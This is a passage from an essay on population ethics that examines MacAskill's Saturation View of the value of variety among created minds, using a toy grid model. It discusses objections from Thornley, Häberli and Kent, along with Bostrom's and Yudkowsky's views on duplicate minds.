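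Suppose red is in a corner, purple is in the edge cell beside it, and turquoise is in another corner. The population has two red minds, with welfare 3 and 5, a purple mind with welfare 6, and a turquoise mind with welfare −4.

- The red minds reach four cells and add 2 to each. The purple mind reaches six cells, including those four, and adds 1 to each.
- Four cells therefore have a positive intensity of 3, and two have a positive intensity of 1. Their total brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
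- The turquoise mind adds a negative intensity of 1 to four cells, for a total brightness of 4 × 0.5 = 2.
- The value of the world is 4 − 2 = 2.

Suppose a creator can produce a total welfare of 72. If she puts it all into copies of the purple mind, six cells have an intensity of 12 each, and the world is worth about 5.5. If she divides it equally among the eight outer types, the world is worth about 7.9. More copies of the purple mind could never match that value, because they reach only six cells and so are always worth less than 6 in total.

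The middle cell is there to avoid a problem for total utilitarianism that Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, which implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of wonderful ones. In the toy model, barely good lives light only the middle cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are. MacAskill calls the general form of this assumption "low-welfare confinement".

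### Nine draws or nine placements

To compare a lottery with placement, ignore the spillover between cells and suppose that all nine are equally likely to be drawn. Each draw misses any particular cell with probability 8/9. After nine draws, the expected number of cells with at least one mind is

9 × (1 − (8/9)⁹) ≈ 5.9.

The creator would need about 25 random draws on average to fill all nine cells, because the last few empty ones take a long time to hit. If she places the minds herself, she needs only nine minds. The chance that nine random draws would fill all nine cells is less than one in a thousand.

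The difference in value is less dramatic. Suppose each mind has a welfare of 1, or −1 in a cell where minds would be miserable, and use the same saturation function:

| | Value with 9 minds | Value with 900 minds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one happy mind | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Uniform draws, all cells happy | 3.4 on average | 8.9 on average |
| Even placement, all cells happy | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Uniform draws, three cells miserable | 1.1 on average | 3.0 on average |
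| Placement in the six happy cells | 3.5 | 6.0 |

If the minds in every cell are happy, nine random draws achieve three quarters of the value of placement, and with 900 minds there is hardly any difference. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a monoculture could therefore be fairly satisfied with random draws. But if the minds in some cells are miserable, placement keeps its advantage however many minds there are, because random draws keep filling those cells too.

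The lottery also does much worse if it isn't uniform over the cells. Suppose each draw has a 99% chance of landing in one cell, and the other eight share the remaining 1%. On average, nine draws cover 1.1 cells, and filling all nine cells takes about 2,200 draws. A creator who draws program files uniformly could easily face odds like these, since one type of mind may correspond to far more files than another.

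However, she can only place a mind in a region she knows about and knows how to fill. A random draw could produce a kind of mind that nobody had thought to list. She could combine the two methods by choosing each region deliberately and then drawing a design at random within it. Or she could draw designs from the whole space and discard any whose type she already has. In the nine-cell example, discarding repeated types would take about 25 draws, but she would create only nine minds, as long as she could recognise a mind's type before running it.

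Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of a planner with a map of experiences. It argues that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody can write that knowledge down in advance. This is a good reason to leave minds free to develop after they are created. But a creator still has to choose which minds to start with, and the argument doesn't help with that choice.

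### A measure chosen for its results

Placing minds to cover the space still requires choosing a measure. Suppose three of the nine cells are for humanlike minds and six are for everything else. One population fills the three humanlike cells, and another fills four of the others. If all cells have equal weight, the second population covers more of the space, by 4 to 3. If humanlike cells have twice the weight of the others, the first covers more, by 6 to 4. The creator could use Leinster and Roff's method to derive the weights from distances between minds, but would still have to choose the distances.

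In the Forethought draft, MacAskill suggests that types, distances and sizes may be "themselves axiological notions", meaning they are part of a theory about which outcomes are better. We would choose them so that the theory gives results we find plausible after careful reflection. He doesn't claim to have derived the right measure from the nature of minds, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support these notions.

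A creator who chooses a measure to fit her values has a reason for her choice, which answers one charge of arbitrariness. But if the measure depends on her values, variety can't settle a dispute between people who value different things. Someone who thinks only human lives are worth much could give nearly all the weight to the humanlike cells, then correctly report that a population of humanlike minds covers most of the space.

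The same concession weakens the solution to the repugnant conclusion. Lammens calls low-welfare confinement ad hoc, because barely good lives might come in more varieties than wonderful ones. MacAskill can reply that if we find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable, we have already judged that variety among barely good lives isn't worth much. But then the theory doesn't give anyone who accepts the conclusion a new reason to reject it.

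He also offers an independent defence. Some experiences, such as a creative insight, can't be only barely good, whereas a bike ride can be anything from barely good to wonderful. If few types of experience are *always* barely good, those that can be barely good make up only part of the space. This is plausible for single experiences but less so for whole lives, because a life full of joy and misery can be as varied as any other and still be barely worth living. The argument also relies on human experiences, which are little evidence of how many kinds of mild contentment other minds could have.

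Judgements about familiar cases probably won't settle the measure for unfamiliar minds, which is where the creator most needs it. Most people can say whether a world of a billion Noras lacks something, but few have any view on whether octopus-like minds should take up more of the space than minds that spend a century proving theorems. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, published in May, MacAskill says that a future with many kinds of joyful humanlike lives but no alien ones could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. That claim depends on giving a lot of weight to alien kinds of life, and people have very little basis for deciding how much.

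### Variety that nobody notices

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. Turning Homogeneity into Variety would make some people's lives worse and nobody's better, and it is hard to see how we could justify that to the people who lose out.

MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is better for each person. Anyone who thinks art or the natural environment has value apart from its benefits to people must also sometimes reject the Pareto principle. He adds that choosing a varied life makes some moments less good than they could have been, but that this is no serious objection to the choice, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, we can reason about the universe in the same way.

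This comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who chooses a varied life can remember it, look forward to the rest of it and be glad she isn't repeating herself, but nobody lives through all the lives in a universe. MacAskill admits that saying we are all living one life is a poetic way of putting his point, and a reader who rejects that idea has no reason to extend her preference for a varied life to a varied population.

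A later critic illustrates the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has an hour-long massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second world, both have the meal. Everyone's experience is equally good in both worlds, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other, but the first world is better on the Saturation View. The critic thinks we reach this verdict only by imagining an onlooker who sees into both rooms and likes the contrast. The critic calls this onlooker a "reified referent", because we talk about someone who doesn't exist as if their preferences counted.

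Nobody experiences the sum of everyone's happiness either, which is a difficulty for the critic. The critic replies that adding up welfare only counts what people feel, whereas valuing variety brings in a relation between experiences that nobody feels. That difference is real, but nobody feels the choice to add feelings, rather than average them or give priority to the worst off, either. The critic concedes that the comparison is puzzling.

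Thornley's objection has less force for a creator than for someone who could change existing lives. As in the non-identity problem, a creator who chooses Nora, Omar and Mira instead of three Noras makes nobody worse off. Parfit's principle would still count against her choice, because Omar's and Mira's lives are less good than Nora's.

### Suffering in crowded regions

If variety makes good lives more valuable, it might also make bad lives worse. MacAskill imagines Satan choosing between two hells with the same number of people, one where everyone suffers a different torture and one where everyone is an exact copy of the first hell's worst-off victim. He is weakly inclined to think the varied hell is worse. Many people disagree, and one forum commenter says all that matters is having less suffering.

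MacAskill answers that his view does not have to imply this verdict. A version with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience would treat varied and uniform torture alike. He could also let suffering add up without limit, as total utilitarians do. But then a guaranteed, enormous amount of suffering could be better than a near-certain utopia with a tiny risk of even more suffering. He wants to avoid conclusions like this, in which tiny probabilities outweigh everything else.

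If suffering does saturate, adding more of it to a cell that already contains a lot makes little difference to the total. Suppose the minds in one cell have a total welfare of −999. Under the earlier saturation function, the cell's negative brightness is 0.999, so further suffering there can add at most 0.001. A single mind with a welfare of 0.01 in an empty cell adds about 0.0099. Creating that mind together with a trillion more victims of the same torture would therefore improve the world. Tobias Häberli points out in the forum discussion that the torture is just as bad for the new victims even if others have already suffered it.

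MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He thinks any theory that limits how bad things can get will have a similar problem if we also maximise expected value. Suppose you don't know whether the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You could do something that would add one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full. If the badness of the full universe is close enough to its limit, the theory implies that you should do it. He would reduce the problem by setting the limit astronomically high, so that further suffering would count for little only after an astronomical number of very similar victims. Such cases would then be very rare but just as disturbing, and a creator who kept drawing minds forever would eventually reach them.

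The value of a new mind can also depend on minds it doesn't affect. Philosophers call a theory separable if we can compare two options without considering people whom neither option affects. The Saturation View isn't separable, so whether we should create Omar might depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived, or on whether people like him exist in another galaxy.

In the Forethought draft, MacAskill argues that this dependence is limited. He thinks each mind should affect only a tiny part of the space, so the Egyptians matter to Omar's case only if they were very like him. The saturation function can also stay almost straight for a long time. One of his examples differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 when a region is half lit. So for small or varied populations, his view gives nearly the same answers as adding up welfare. Häberli replies that the repugnant conclusion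 also involves enormous populations, so a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss its own strange results because they involve enormous populations. He also finds it odd that the value of our lives should depend on distant aliens we will probably never know about.

In the version MacAskill prefers, the units that fill the space are single experiences, not whole lives. He chooses experiences because, if lives were the units, it could be better to help someone with an unusual life than someone worse off with an ordinary one. With experiences as the units, a population doesn't need many different minds to be varied. One long-lived mind that kept having new experiences could cover much of the space, and the creator would need other designs only for experiences that this mind couldn't have.

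### What a second copy adds

Placement, unlike a lottery, lets the creator avoid duplicates completely. Whether she should avoid them depends on what a duplicate is worth. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He defends the first answer, which he calls Duplication, over the second, which he calls Unification.

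His main argument is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be nothing wrong with it. Torturing someone would also do no harm if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. And if the universe is infinite, as current evidence suggests it may well be, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any new pain or pleasure.

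Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few mistakenly get 3.1. We trust our reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common. But if identical experiences count only once, every possible experience of reading either number occurs exactly once, and the correct reading is no longer more common.

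Others doubt that there is a definite number of copies. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a forum post, discusses the view that copies can't matter for this reason. Bostrom considers dividing every wire of a computer lengthwise. Inserting a sheet of insulation down the middle of the wires creates two computers, because each half could then run independently, whereas only imagining a line there changes nothing. He accepts that partial insulation gives intermediate cases, and even that there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, so the number can be meaningful even when it isn't whole.

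In Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job", God uses something like Unification to explain why he made imperfect worlds. Two people in perfect bliss would be one person, so he could add to the good in existence only by creating people whose lives were different. MacAskill considered basing his own view on Unification but decided against it, because a slight change in the colour of a background object would make a copy count as a completely new experience. The best future could then consist of countless lives that differ only in trivial details.

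The physicist Adrian Kent closes this loophole in *Replication Ethics* (2017). He imagines that we can run simulated lives on isolated computers, either one woman, Alice, living her life many times or the same number of different people each living once. All the lives would be equally good, and none would affect anyone outside. He calls it replication inferiority if repeating Alice's life is worth less than running different lives, and replication futility if repeating it adds nothing. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion Alices would be less good than a billion different people. He also thinks it may be unfair to give all the lives to Alice when others could have had one.

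Kent then supposes that one pixel in the visual field of a second Alice is briefly a slightly different shade. If an exact copy is worth nothing, this copy can hardly be worth much more. The views therefore disagree about both exact and near copies:

| View | Value of a second, identical Nora | Value of a second Nora with one trivial difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with Duplication | a whole life | a whole life |
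| Total utilitarianism with Unification | nothing | a whole life |
| Replication futility | nothing | almost nothing |
| Saturation View | almost a whole life | almost a whole life |

On the Saturation View, the value of another copy approaches zero only as very many similar minds accumulate. This seems the most sensible of the four views if one thinks that a second happy Nora is worth having but a trillion would be a waste.

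Discounting near-copies requires a distance between lives, and Kent worries that someone might use one to decide that people with similar jobs, houses and opinions count for less than a more varied group. He suggests that any sensible distance might treat all existing humans as completely different from one another, but he isn't sure the same is true of two worker ants. If the space of possible lives is compact, which roughly means that finitely many small regions can cover it, any large enough population must contain two lives that are almost the same. A creator who places minds carefully can make more of them before this happens.

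### If every possible mind already exists

The space of possible minds may already be covered. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's point that several theories in physics imply a universe large enough to contain every physical possibility. If space is infinite, for example, you should expect an exact duplicate of yourself within about 10^(10^29) metres. In such a universe, deciding not to create someone here doesn't deprive them of existence, because they exist elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that we should worry less about creating more people and more about giving good lives to those in our own region.

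He then applies this to variety. The value he sees in creating new people depends on their being different, so it shrinks as more of the possible people come to exist. Quality then matters more. He compares this to music, where we should want new kinds if hardly any exists, but should want to hear the best of it if composers have already written almost everything worth hearing.

Several commenters object that if every possible mind exists anyway, nothing we do makes a difference. Yudkowsky answers that we might still change how *much* of each mind exists, or what proportion of its copies have good lives. He says he is confused about what this means, but he needs some such answer, because otherwise improving people's lives would be as pointless as creating new people.

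The Saturation View has the same problem. One of MacAskill's readers points out that in an infinite and varied universe, every region of the space would already be saturated, so no good deed could add any value. The Forethought draft suggests using infinitesimals, so that one more happy life always adds something. Making a happy mind would then be better than making none, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

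If the universe is that large, every physically possible mind already exists, so neither a lottery nor careful placement can increase coverage. A creator who also accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion would have no reason to prefer an unusual design to a familiar one for the sake of variety. She would do best to create minds whose lives she could make good, and then look after them.
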